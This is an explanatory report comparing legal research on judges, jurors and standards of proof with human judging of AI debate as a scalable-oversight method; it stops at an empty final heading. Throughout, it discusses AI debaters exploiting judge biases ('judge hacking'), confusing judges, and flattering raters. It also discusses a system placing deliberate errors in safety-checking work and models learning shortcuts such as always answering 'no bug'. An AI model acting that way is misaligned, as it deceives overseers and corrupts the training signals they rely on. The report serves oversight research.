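# What research on judges and jurors can and cannot tell us about humans judging AI debates

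## How trials and AI debates reach a decision

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, usually a person, picks the answer that seems correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. Developers commonly train a system by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for high ratings, but this stops working once the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. Debate is one of several proposed methods, known as scalable oversight, for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly.

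Courts have long used a procedure similar to AI debate. Two advocates, each trying to win, present opposing accounts to someone who did not see the events and often knows little about the subject. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have studied how well judges and jurors decide, and whether they decide better with more adjudicator sophistication, meaning the training, experience, subject knowledge and reasoning skill that a person brings to the decision. Irving and his co-authors also compared debate to trials, where lawyers have experts explain technical matters to judges and juries with no background in them. They thought that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help people design better debates. How much the court research can tell us about AI debate depends on how similar the two procedures are.

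### A common-law trial

In common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, earlier court decisions guide or bind later ones, and the opposing parties present most of the case. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, describes how cases start in those courts. In a civil case, a plaintiff files a complaint against a defendant, who may file an answer. In a serious criminal case, a government lawyer presents evidence to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that issues a formal accusation if it agrees that the accused probably committed the crime. A defendant who pleads not guilty goes to trial.

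The two sides take turns during the trial, an exchange that the Judicial Learning Center, a US civics education organisation, describes as central to the procedure. The plaintiff's lawyer or the prosecutor makes an opening statement, and the defence follows. The first side then presents its evidence: documents, objects, and witnesses who answer its lawyer's questions about what they personally know. The opposing lawyer cross-examines these witnesses, and the defence then presents its own evidence. Expert witnesses may also give opinions based on their specialist knowledge. In a suit over a botched operation, for example, the jury may hear two surgeons disagree about what a competent colleague would have done.

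The Judicial Learning Center's *The Judge and The Jury* explains that a jury decides the disputed facts and gives the verdict, while the trial judge rules on questions of law. In trials without a jury, the trial judge does both. The "fact-finder" is whoever decides the facts, whether jury or judge. When there is a jury, the trial judge can keep some evidence from it. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, for instance, a court may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, or of unfair prejudice, substantially outweighs its value as proof. O'Keefe's *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* suggests borrowing exclusion rules like this one for AI debate.

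The losing side can often appeal, although US prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. Appeal courts call no witnesses and defer heavily to the fact-finder's view of the facts, as Studies De Jure's *Trial and Appellate Courts* explains. They work from the record, the closed body of testimony and exhibits from the trial, and the appellant has to show a legal error that affected the result. As a result, most cases end without anybody learning whether the fact-finder was right, so court data rarely include ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the decision.

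### An AI debate, step by step

In the 2018 game, both systems see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The debate judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning. The judge's instructions can be as simple as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing.

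Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she loses. By design, the judge hears nothing about beaches or the length of the flight. The full case for Bali is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each steers toward the point where its opponent looks weakest, so the path they take is evidence about the ones they skipped. For the same reason, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the other side's case, whereas human competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered.

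All this depends on the proposal's central claim, that it is harder for a debater to lie than for its opponent to expose the lie. The proposal says that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Experimenters have changed the second step. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that they could measure how often the judge found the truth. This requires one debater to argue for something false, which the original design deliberately avoided so as not to explicitly reward anyone for fooling the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one system propose an answer and a second, the critic, decide whether to agree. The version with assigned answers looks most like a trial, where a lawyer generally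 argues the client's side whatever the lawyer privately believes.

In the 2023 experiment, the debaters had read a short science-fiction story and the judge had not. The judge first stated a probability for each answer. The two debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge chose to stop. A turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, which were the only part of a debater's case that the judge could be sure was true. The judge could ask questions or tell a debater to prove a particular point, which is more than most jurors can do.

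The judge's score was $\log_2 p - 0.05t$, where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once, undecided between the answers, scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, and one who ends 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. This rule heavily penalizes misplaced confidence, and judges do best by reporting their real uncertainty. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave to that debater's answer.

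Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a simpler format in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The two sides wrote simultaneously in every round because earlier work had suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second.

In AI debate training, the verdict becomes a reward, a use with no real counterpart in court. After the judge decides, the training algorithm makes the winner's moves more likely in future. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model this way on mathematics problems. The same model acted as the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which attacked it. A weaker AI model stood in for the human judge and voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes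 went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so under the 2018 proposal, developers would train a second model to predict them and let it judge most debates. After training, a user can take the system's opening answer without holding a debate, on the theory that the system has learned to give answers that would hold up against an opponent's arguments.

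### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opponent adds anything. In consultancy, a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to persuade the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline, with a consultant who had an even chance of defending the correct or the incorrect answer. They doubled the length limits so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. The judge could question the consultant and chose when to stop.

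They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. A model trained this way may drift into telling raters what they want to hear, and the consultant is instructed to do so. Judges in the study did better with debate than with consultancy.

How much such a win means depends on the consultant. Elasky and colleagues object that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would never have endorsed is an artificially weak baseline. In their "open" consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it actually produced. A lead over the forced version shows that an opponent protects the judge against a consultant determined to mislead, but not whether debate also beats a single consultant that is mostly trying to be right. A developer choosing a training method would care about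 the second comparison.

### Why the debate judge's ability matters

A wrong verdict in court harms the people in that case, whereas a debate judge who errs predictably during training rewards whichever debater exploits the error, and the model learns to do it again. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins this way instead of by being right. People do make predictable errors of this kind. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that style of argument alone moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training, therefore lists human input that reliably rewards correct answers among its key assumptions.

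*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the best-known account of how the judge's ability affects debate, describing debate as an amplifier of that ability. A strong judge can follow an argument she could not have invented, check it for consistency, and drop a bias once a debater points it out, so debate helps her reach answers she could not reach alone. A weak judge accepts whatever supports an existing belief and resists any demonstration that the evidence for it is bad, so debaters learn to appeal to that belief, and the verdicts are worse than if the judge had answered alone. If this is right, debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it.

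They offered the threshold only as an intuition and named two ways it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They did not know whether people are above or below it. The 2018 proposal had raised the same possibility, based on an analogy with complexity theory. It also raised a concern about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

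A threshold would make the choice of judges a central design decision, and Irving and Askell looked to forecasting research for a way to make it. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" kept their lead over years, and much of it came from methods that others could practise. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still improved accuracy a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges" whose verdicts would be safe to use for training AI.

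Irving and Askell acknowledge a weakness in the analogy with forecasters. Events eventually show whether a forecaster was right, but debate is meant for questions with no such check, since developers could otherwise train on the check directly. Experimenters therefore have to pick judges using questions with known answers and hope that they also judge well on the rest, so Irving and Askell ask whether judging ability generalises across subjects. They note that expertise often doesn't, but that the ability to evaluate an argument is different from knowledge of a field and might generalise better. They had no data on this. Court research is relevant because trial judges spend their careers deciding disputes in fields they never studied.

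A judge can decide wrongly without being biased or gullible, as an informal trial shows. Researchers had two people debate a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realize this, so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

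### Debate beside litigation

Michael and colleagues went further than most in asking what the record of adversarial justice implies for AI. Supporters of the adversarial system argue that a zealous advocate on each side will bring out the best evidence. Michael and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale, since in many of the consultancies that misled a judge, key evidence had stayed hidden because no opponent was there to produce it. They also discussed critics' complaints that outcomes depend on which side has the more skilful lawyer, and that American prosecutors tend to have more money than the defence, as well as help from the police and forensic laboratories. Critics also object that advocates spring evidence on each other at trial, and that proceedings are so long and costly that defendants accept plea bargains instead, sometimes against their own interests.

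Several of these complaints lose their force when both debaters are copies of one model, because neither side can hire a better advocate and a long exchange costs little to run. However, "AI safety via debate" warned that speaking first or second might give an advantage even between identical players, and suggested simultaneous statements or a second debate with the order reversed. Using identical debaters also does not address the capability gap, the difference in knowledge and reasoning between the debaters and the judge.

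Many legal systems outside the common-law world use an inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral magistrate directs the investigation and presents the evidence. Michael and colleagues argue that an AI system would need an incentive to seek the truth before it could play that role, and giving AI systems that incentive is the problem debate is supposed to solve. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that the old argument over which legal system finds more truth cannot settle which procedure to use for AI, because only the adversarial one is available at the outset. Michael and colleagues leave open whether weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth in the limit.

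### When a court finding carries over

The reasoning about matched debaters suggests that, in general, a finding about courts carries over to AI debate if the mechanism that produced it also operates there. For example, if the better-funded side wins more often in court because it has better lawyers, that finding would not carry over to a debate between copies of one model.

Anchoring, the pull of an early number or framing on later judgement, should be expected to some degree in people judging AI debates. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of human and automated decisions in the justice system, lists it among the biases that controlled experiments have found in both jurors and professional judges. People start from a first impression and adjust it too little, and a debate judge who reads one side's case before the other's also starts from a first impression. The size of the effect is harder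 to predict, because legal experiments on anchoring often ask for a figure, such as a prison term or a sum in damages, and a debate judge choosing between two answers may have no figure to adjust. When nobody knows the mechanism behind a court finding, the finding can suggest an experiment on debate judges, but the experiment still has to be run.

Five differences between trials and AI debates come up repeatedly when we apply the test. First, a trial has to end a dispute with a final verdict that the parties and the public will accept, while a debate verdict is useful to a developer only to the extent that it is correct. Second, the law places the burden of proof on one side and sets a standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before that side wins, whereas a debate judge normally picks the more likely answer. Third, exclusion rules keep some relevant evidence from a jury,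 while most debate formats have no similar restrictions except limits on length. Fourth, a court decides on a closed record, but developers can extend a debate, rerun it, or look for new evidence. Fifth, other human experts can match and challenge an expert witness's knowledge, while a superhuman debater might know and reason far beyond anyone available to check it.

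## Legal theory on what a verdict is for and how certain it must be

Courts announce either that the defendant did what the other side alleges or that the claim has failed, and the parties are bound by the verdict. A court could in principle announce how likely the allegation is to be true instead. Legal theorists disagree about how much giving definite verdicts serves accuracy and how much it serves other aims. This matters here because some research evaluates judges and jurors against those other aims, which are much less important in AI debate.

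### Verdicts that people can accept

The law professor Charles Nesson argued in "The Evidence or the Event?" (1985) that courts aim at verdicts the public will accept as accounts of what happened. He restated the thesis in *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus* (1986) and applied it to a real lawsuit. A legal rule specifies what follows if a certain event happened, so a court must reach a conclusion about the event before it can apply the rule. In Nesson's view, the "probable" conclusion in law is the one that best achieves a just and acceptable resolution, which is different from having good betting odds.

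The plaintiff in the lawsuit, John Lilley, had emptied drums of Agent Orange, a herbicide containing dioxin, as a serviceman in Vietnam. He died of leukaemia in 1976. A doctor gave the opinion that dioxin had caused the cancer, but the judge, Jack Weinstein, rejected the claim without a trial because no acceptable study of veterans had found a causal link. Nesson thought Weinstein had applied a scientist's standard, and that a treating doctor's standard should have been enough. A scientist can suspend judgement until there is a better study, but a doctor or a court often has to decide now.

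Nesson then compared two verdicts that rest on the same 70% belief. In one, a jury decides who caused a collision. In the other, a jury decides that dioxin caused the cancer of the plaintiff, Lilley, before scientists know whether dioxin causes cancer in people at all. The collision generates no new evidence, so the first verdict becomes less likely to be proven wrong as time passes. Scientists will go on studying dioxin, and they may show that the second jury was mistaken. Nesson suspected that any court would hesitate to find for Lilley if a definitive study were due in two years, and that a court would risk less embarrassment by ruling against him for lack of proof. He didn't think courts should give in to this worry, since doing so would systematically disadvantage plaintiffs.

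In AI debate, by contrast, the most useful questions to give a judge are those that later evidence will settle, because they let us measure how good the judge is.

Courts also protect their verdicts by limiting when they can be reviewed. In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), prisoners convicted in state courts asked federal courts to review their convictions through habeas corpus, a petition that challenges the legal basis for holding someone. The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)* notes that many people credit the case with broadening this kind of review. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but complained about prisoners who repeatedly filed the same petition. He wrote that "we are infallible only because we are final," meaning that the Supreme Court's finality did not come from being right. He reasoned that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some of the decisions,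 and that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

Jackson added that a judgment usually stays binding even if new facts emerge, apart from a limited chance of a new trial. He accepted that a prisoner with new evidence could file a new habeas petition. He wanted to stop repeated litigation of the same question on the same evidence, which burdened the courts and, according to a resolution by the states' chief justices, damaged public confidence in them. Neither reason has much force against a developer who puts the same AI debate to ten different judges. Repeating a debate costs little compared with a trial, and the spread of answers shows how much the verdict depends on the judge.

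Much of the evidence on what makes people accept a verdict comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), he interviewed 652 people in Chicago about a recent experience with the police or courts. He measured how favourable the outcome and treatment had been, and whether people thought the outcome and the procedure were fair. Adding the fairness judgements to a statistical model of people's satisfaction and their views of the authorities raised the share of variation it explained by an average of 24 percentage points. Adding favourability to a model that already contained fairness raised that share by about one point. However, only 23% of these people had been to court; the rest had called the police or been stopped by them.

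*How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* (Tyler and Sevier, 2014) reports a survey of 1,603 US adults about courts. Perceived fairness of procedure was the strongest predictor of whether people saw the courts as legitimate, and perceived accuracy came second. Most of the effect of procedure did not depend on a belief that fair procedures find the truth. The survey measured opinions about courts in general, and only 9% of the respondents had recent experience of one. It did not measure how often courts are right.

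The same article reviews earlier work in which people associated adversarial procedure with justice and inquisitorial procedure with truth. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who founded this line of research, later proposed handling scientific disputes in two stages. A court would first establish the facts by inquisitorial methods, and advocates would then argue over the just result. AI debate uses advocates to establish the facts, which Thibaut and Walker wanted to do by inquisitorial methods, so the popularity of adversarial trials is poor evidence for AI debate.

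### Accuracy as the main aim

Other theorists put accuracy first. Laudan's *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006) starts from the premise that a criminal trial exists mainly to find out the truth about a crime, and criticises rules of evidence and procedure that get in the way. According to *Review of Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2009), the core of his reasoning is that a just result depends on working out correctly who did what to whom. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly assessed institutions, including trials, by how well they lead people to true beliefs.

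Legal theorists can accept that truth matters without putting it first. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, argued that even if mathematical methods made trials significantly more accurate, they would conflict too much with other values for courts to use them generally. Summers (2023), in *The Epistemic Ambitions of the Criminal Trial*, ties proof to the rights of the accused and to treating people in a way that leads the public to accept the verdict. Such arguments give courts reasons to give up some accuracy, but they give a developer training a model on factual questions almost no reason to do the same.

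Most usefully for this report, Laudan separates reducing the number of trial errors from distributing them, which means deciding whether a false conviction or a false acquittal is worse and making the worse one happen less often. He puts various concerns unrelated to trial error in a third group. More sophisticated adjudicators would mainly help reduce errors, while the standard of proof distributes them.

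### The standard of proof as a threshold

In many countries, a criminal court may convict only if the evidence supports guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the court must otherwise acquit. In most US civil cases, the plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. We can derive both standards from one calculation if we put numbers on the harm that mistakes cause.

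Let $p$ be the probability that the defendant is guilty. Let $D_i$ be the harm of convicting an innocent person and $D_g$ the harm of acquitting a guilty one, and suppose that correct verdicts do no harm. A conviction is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected harm is $(1-p)D_i$. The expected harm of an acquittal is $pD_g$. Convicting does less expected harm when

$$(1-p)D_i < pD_g, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{1 + D_g/D_i}.$$

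If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the usual reading of the civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then $D_g/D_i = 0.1$ and the threshold is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91.

Courts using this threshold do not necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict, because the mixture of errors depends on the cases that come to court as well as on the threshold. Suppose 1,000 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty. A court would convict them all, and about 50 innocent people would go to prison while no guilty person went free. If each were 85% likely to be guilty, the court would acquit them all, and about 850 guilty people would go free.

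Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, finds the usual defences of these standards weak. High stakes, which writers often cite to justify the criminal standard, make false acquittals worse as well as false convictions, and multiplying $D_g$ and $D_i$ by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. He suspects that much of the 50% rule's appeal is that 50% is an obvious number to settle on. He points out that a doctor choosing a treatment weighs its benefit to a patient who has the disease against its harm to one who doesn't, rather than applying a fixed percentage, because no single percentage suits every disease.

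Kaplow's larger objection is that the calculation above considers only defendants already in court, while the threshold also affects what people do beforehand. If plaintiffs can win easily, fewer people do harmful things, but some also give up useful activities that might look like wrongdoing. For example, doctors may avoid high-risk patients for fear of a malpractice suit. Kaplow argues that the best threshold balances deterrence against this chilling effect, and that in plausible settings a stricter standard can increase the number of false convictions.

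The objection applies more strongly to AI debate training than to court. A training verdict doesn't compensate or imprison anyone, so nearly all of its effect is on what the debaters do next time. If a developer rewarded a proposed answer only when the debate judge was at least 91% sure of it, few wrong answers would earn the reward, but the system might also learn to give safe, uninformative answers to hard questions, much as the doctors avoid difficult patients.

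A civil trial can also be read as a comparison between two stories, which makes it more like a debate. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that the civil standard is a ratio of probabilities, not an absolute threshold of 0.5. If the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.4 and the defendant's has 0.2, with other possibilities making up the rest, the plaintiff fails an absolute test but wins the comparison. A debate judge who must pick one of two answers makes the same kind of comparison. When the debaters are free to choose their answers, the winning answer may still be more likely wrong than right.

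### A probable conclusion that courts refuse

Courts sometimes reject a claim that clearly passes the threshold. In a hypothetical case that Nesson made famous, a driver on a dark road swerves to avoid a bus coming down the centre line and hits a tree. The driver cannot identify the bus but proves that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses there. With no other evidence, the probability that Blue Bus is responsible is about 0.8.

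Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* describes a Massachusetts precedent, known as the Smith rule, under which the driver recovers nothing. If the company caused 80 of 100 such accidents, in line with its share of the traffic, a court that followed the rule would make 80 mistakes, while one that always found for the driver would make 20.

In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) quotes a Massachusetts judge who justified decisions of this kind on the ground that favourable odds are not enough, because the evidence must produce an actual belief that the claim is true. Cohen himself objected to what happens when a court applies the odds to everyone in the same position. He imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. Each spectator had a 0.501 probability of being a gatecrasher, so the organisers could sue all 1,000 and collect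 an admission fee from each, including the 499 who had already paid. Blue Bus would likewise pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, including the fifth that other companies had caused.

Nesson explained the refusal by arguing that the public would not accept the verdict as a finding about this bus. The evidence concerns buses in general, so people would see the verdict as a bet. He allowed that the discomfort might disappear if the figure were 95%. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different explanation, that such a verdict is not sensitive to the truth. Blue Bus would have 80% of the traffic whichever bus had been on the road that night, so a verdict based on that share would have been the same if the company were innocent. By contrast, an eyewitness who is right only 80% of the time would probably have reported another colour if the bus had been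 another colour.

They argued that this matters to the law mainly because of incentives. If market share decides these cases, Blue Bus pays no matter how carefully its drivers drive, and a company with 20% of the traffic never pays. Requiring evidence about the particular bus gives each company a reason to drive safely. On this account, courts that refuse to rely on market share accept more mistakes in today's cases in exchange for fewer accidents later, the same sort of trade that Kaplow describes.

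A debate judge who only wanted the best estimate for a single question should use the 80% figure. In training, though, the incentive argument also applies. Suppose that four in five programs of some type contain no serious bug. A judge who always sides with "no bug" is right 80% of the time, and a system in training would learn to say "no bug" without reading the code. The developer could let the judge start from the base rate, instead of banning it as the Smith rule in effect does, and reward a debater for how much its evidence about this particular program improves on that rate.

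### One belief, scored two ways

Suppose a fact-finder has heard the whole case and thinks the defendant is 85% likely to be guilty. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, convicting has an expected harm of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and acquitting has an expected harm of 0.85, so the fact-finder should acquit. If such beliefs are well calibrated, 85 of every 100 defendants like this one are guilty, and a fact-finder who follows the law correctly will acquit all 100, including the 85 who are guilty.

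A forecaster with the same belief would simply report it. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the reported probability and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for different ways of reporting the same 85% belief.

| Report | Score if guilty | Score if innocent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
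| 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| "Guilty", counted as 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| "Undecided", counted as 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Not guilty", counted as 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |

The honest report does best, and the legally correct verdict does worst by far. The comparison is unfair to the law in one respect, because an acquittal covers every belief below the threshold, from near certainty of innocence to strong suspicion, and not just a zero chance of guilt. Laudan (2010), in *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?*, asked whether a two-verdict system is satisfactory. For hundreds of years, Scottish juries had a third verdict, "not proven", whose legal meaning nobody had settled. Whiteley, in *Three-Verdict Problem*, proposes that jurors should say "guilty" or "not guilty" only when they believe it and use "not proven" for every other state of mind, which would make "not proven" close to an abstention.

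A debate judge can have all of this flexibility and more. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, for example, judges reported probabilities and chose when to stop. A developer can reopen a question when new evidence appears and replace the old answer. Some protocols can also decline to answer. In the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns probabilities to them. If small changes in those probabilities would change the result, the protocol returns no answer, so the instability makes the protocol less useful but does not lead it to give a false answer.

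But hedged verdicts also have a drawback, because they can reward a debater for confusing the judge. A debater defending a wrong answer, who expects an attentive judge to give that answer a 10% chance of being right, gains a great deal by confusing the judge into reporting 50%. Courts deal with confusion through the burden of proof, which makes it count against the prosecution in a criminal trial. Where one system proposes an answer and another criticises it, a developer could copy this by making the proposer lose whenever the judge is unsure, but the critic would then have a reason to cause confusion. When an experimenter has assigned the two answers at random, neither side is an obvious choice to bear the burden.

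### When no single verdict is decisive

Correcting mistakes later is a good plan only if they do little damage in the meantime. Buhl and colleagues base their case for debate training on this condition, which they take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and call a low-stakes setting. Let $\rho$ be the most damage a single decision could do, and $k$ the delay before the developer retrains the system. The setting is low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Given a perfect training objective, the total loss over $T$ time steps, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is then at most on the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. Quadrupling the number of steps only doubles this bound, so the bound on the average loss per step halves.

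Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another copy runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper before the developers reset the data centre. During this work, the developers continue to use debates to score the system's answers and actions, and keep retraining it on the results. A wrong verdict on one experiment might waste a few days but would not by itself cause a catastrophe, so the developer can tolerate a small error rate where a criminal court would worry about each case.

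The argument depends on errors staying small and scattered. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions and 100 of them are bad. Scattered, those mistakes may be harmless, but a system that could choose where to make them might make all 100 in the work that checks whether its successor is safe. Resetting the data centre limits this coordination, and Buhl and colleagues also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman. They consider only questions where they expect people to have less systematic bias, because retraining the system on biased verdicts would teach it the bias instead of removing it.

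The low-stakes assumption fails most plainly when the decision is whether to deploy a powerful system widely. Someone has to say yes or no, and the consequences may come before anyone can reverse the decision. Such a decision resembles a verdict, and the threshold calculation applies to it. If releasing a dangerous system would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the decision-maker should be more than 99% sure the system is safe before releasing it. A debate that leaves the judge 95% sure could provide a good training signal and still fall far short of the certainty needed for release.

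The aims that training could ignore matter again here. People who have to live with a deployed system have a stake in how the decision was made, as the parties to a lawsuit do, and Tyler's findings suggest that they would care about the procedure even if the decision turned out to be right. Like the dioxin verdict, the decision concerns a question that later evidence may settle, possibly through serious harm. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of the kind they sketch. Even if someone could, a person or an institution would still have to decide whether to accept it.

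### Measuring good judging without measuring accuracy

Studies that rate judges by legitimacy are little help in predicting who would judge AI debates well. The survey by Tyler and Sevier found a correlation of 0.31 between believing that courts use fair procedures and believing that they reach accurate verdicts, but neither belief measures how accurate the verdicts were. A trial judge who listens politely and explains the decision may earn trust without being any better at telling which witness is lying. Some of the same habits, such as hearing both sides out before deciding, could help a debate judge, but a study would have to show that they raise accuracy.

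How often judges disagree sets a minimum for their error rate. If two trial judges reach opposite verdicts on the facts in 20% of the cases they both hear, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because two judges with the same training may make the same mistake. In AI debate, a shared mistake would also encourage judge hacking.

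Correct use of a standard of proof is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Two mock jurors who both think guilt is 85% likely will reach opposite verdicts if one understands "beyond reasonable doubt" as 80% and the other as 90%. So when trial judges convict more or less often than jurors, the difference may come from the threshold rather than from skill. *Laudan's Error* describes Laudan's related criticism that the criminal standard turns evidential support into subjective confidence.

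When researchers know who is guilty, they can often tell whether a group demands more proof or reads the evidence better. A group that only demands more proof will convict fewer innocent people but also fewer guilty ones, whereas a group that reads the evidence better can convict fewer innocent people and more guilty ones. Better reading is the kind of advantage that might carry over to AI debate. Asking for probabilities as well as verdicts makes the comparison easier, because researchers can then score people's beliefs separately from the legal threshold.

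## Formal models of when a weak judge can learn the truth from two advocates

The value of a judge's skill at reading evidence depends on what the advocates can do to the evidence before the judge sees it. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models in which two informed parties with opposed interests try to sway someone who knows less. These models leave out most of the human traits of real judges, but they show which assumptions a weak judge's success depends on.

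### Facts that advocates can hide but not fake

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties know the facts and the decision maker doesn't, but she can verify any fact a party discloses. A party can therefore be silent or vague, but cannot lie.

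A clever enough decision maker may not need competing advocates to learn the truth. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, gives the example of a seller who truthfully says that his petrol has an octane rating of at least 70. A sceptical buyer takes this to mean exactly 70, since a seller with better petrol would have said so. A seller whose petrol is rated 90 therefore has good reason to say 90. Under reasonable assumptions, the buyer does as well as if she had known the rating from the start, but she has to know what the seller has information about and what he wants.

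Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect a decision maker who lacks this knowledge or sophistication. For example, two sellers might both want to hide the same defect. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge or sophistication. AI debate is zero-sum, so this second result applies to it as long as the facts are verifiable.

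Suppose ten inspection records bear on whether a bridge was safe. Seven favour Alice's answer, "safe", and three favour Bob's, "unsafe". Alice and Bob both have all the records. The judge starts at even odds, and each record she sees doubles the odds of the answer it favours. She is naive, meaning that she never considers what she hasn't been shown.

| Who speaks | Records claimed for "safe" and "unsafe" | Naive judge's probability of "safe" |
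|---|---|---|
| Bob alone, records verifiable | 0 and 3 | 11% |
| Both, records verifiable | 7 and 3 | 94% |
| Both, only Bob lies | 7 and 10 | 11% |
| Both lie | 10 and 10 | 50% |

With both advocates and verifiable records, the judge reaches 94%, the same figure she would have reached by reading the whole file, because each side shows her the records the other leaves out. A sceptical judge who knew there were ten records could reach 94% after hearing Bob alone, by assuming the seven missing ones hurt his case.

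If the advocates can invent records, Bob can beat an honest Alice before a naive judge by claiming that all ten records favour him. If both advocates do this, the judge learns nothing. A sophisticated judge would realise that each side will claim all ten whatever the truth is, so she would ignore them both and stay at 50%. This protects her from being misled but leaves her no better informed. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) models the cases in between, where advocates can misreport but face a penalty for doing so. When the penalty is prohibitive, the decision maker can always choose correctly, but when it is moderate, she might receive conflicting advice and choose wrongly.

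Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment that fits the favourable case closely. Two programs argued over which digit appeared in a handwritten image. They did this by revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter, to a classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier had learned from randomly chosen pixels, so it was naive in the same way as the judge of the bridge. Its accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate.

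People seem closer to the naive judge than to the sceptical one. In a laboratory task from Esponda and Vespa (2015), *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, anyone who understood that the evidence was a biased selection could easily correct for it. Essentially no participant corrected for it fully. This is one reason to expect debate to beat consultancy, where the judge hears only one adviser and has to make the correction herself.

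Opposed advocates also have a general reason to disclose. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), either side can always reveal everything, so neither will accept less than it would get under full disclosure. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more. The judge may still be misinformed, because if she wrongly favours each side equally often, both win as often as they would under full disclosure. The paper therefore works out the extra conditions under which the advocates reveal everything.

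### Who pays to find the evidence

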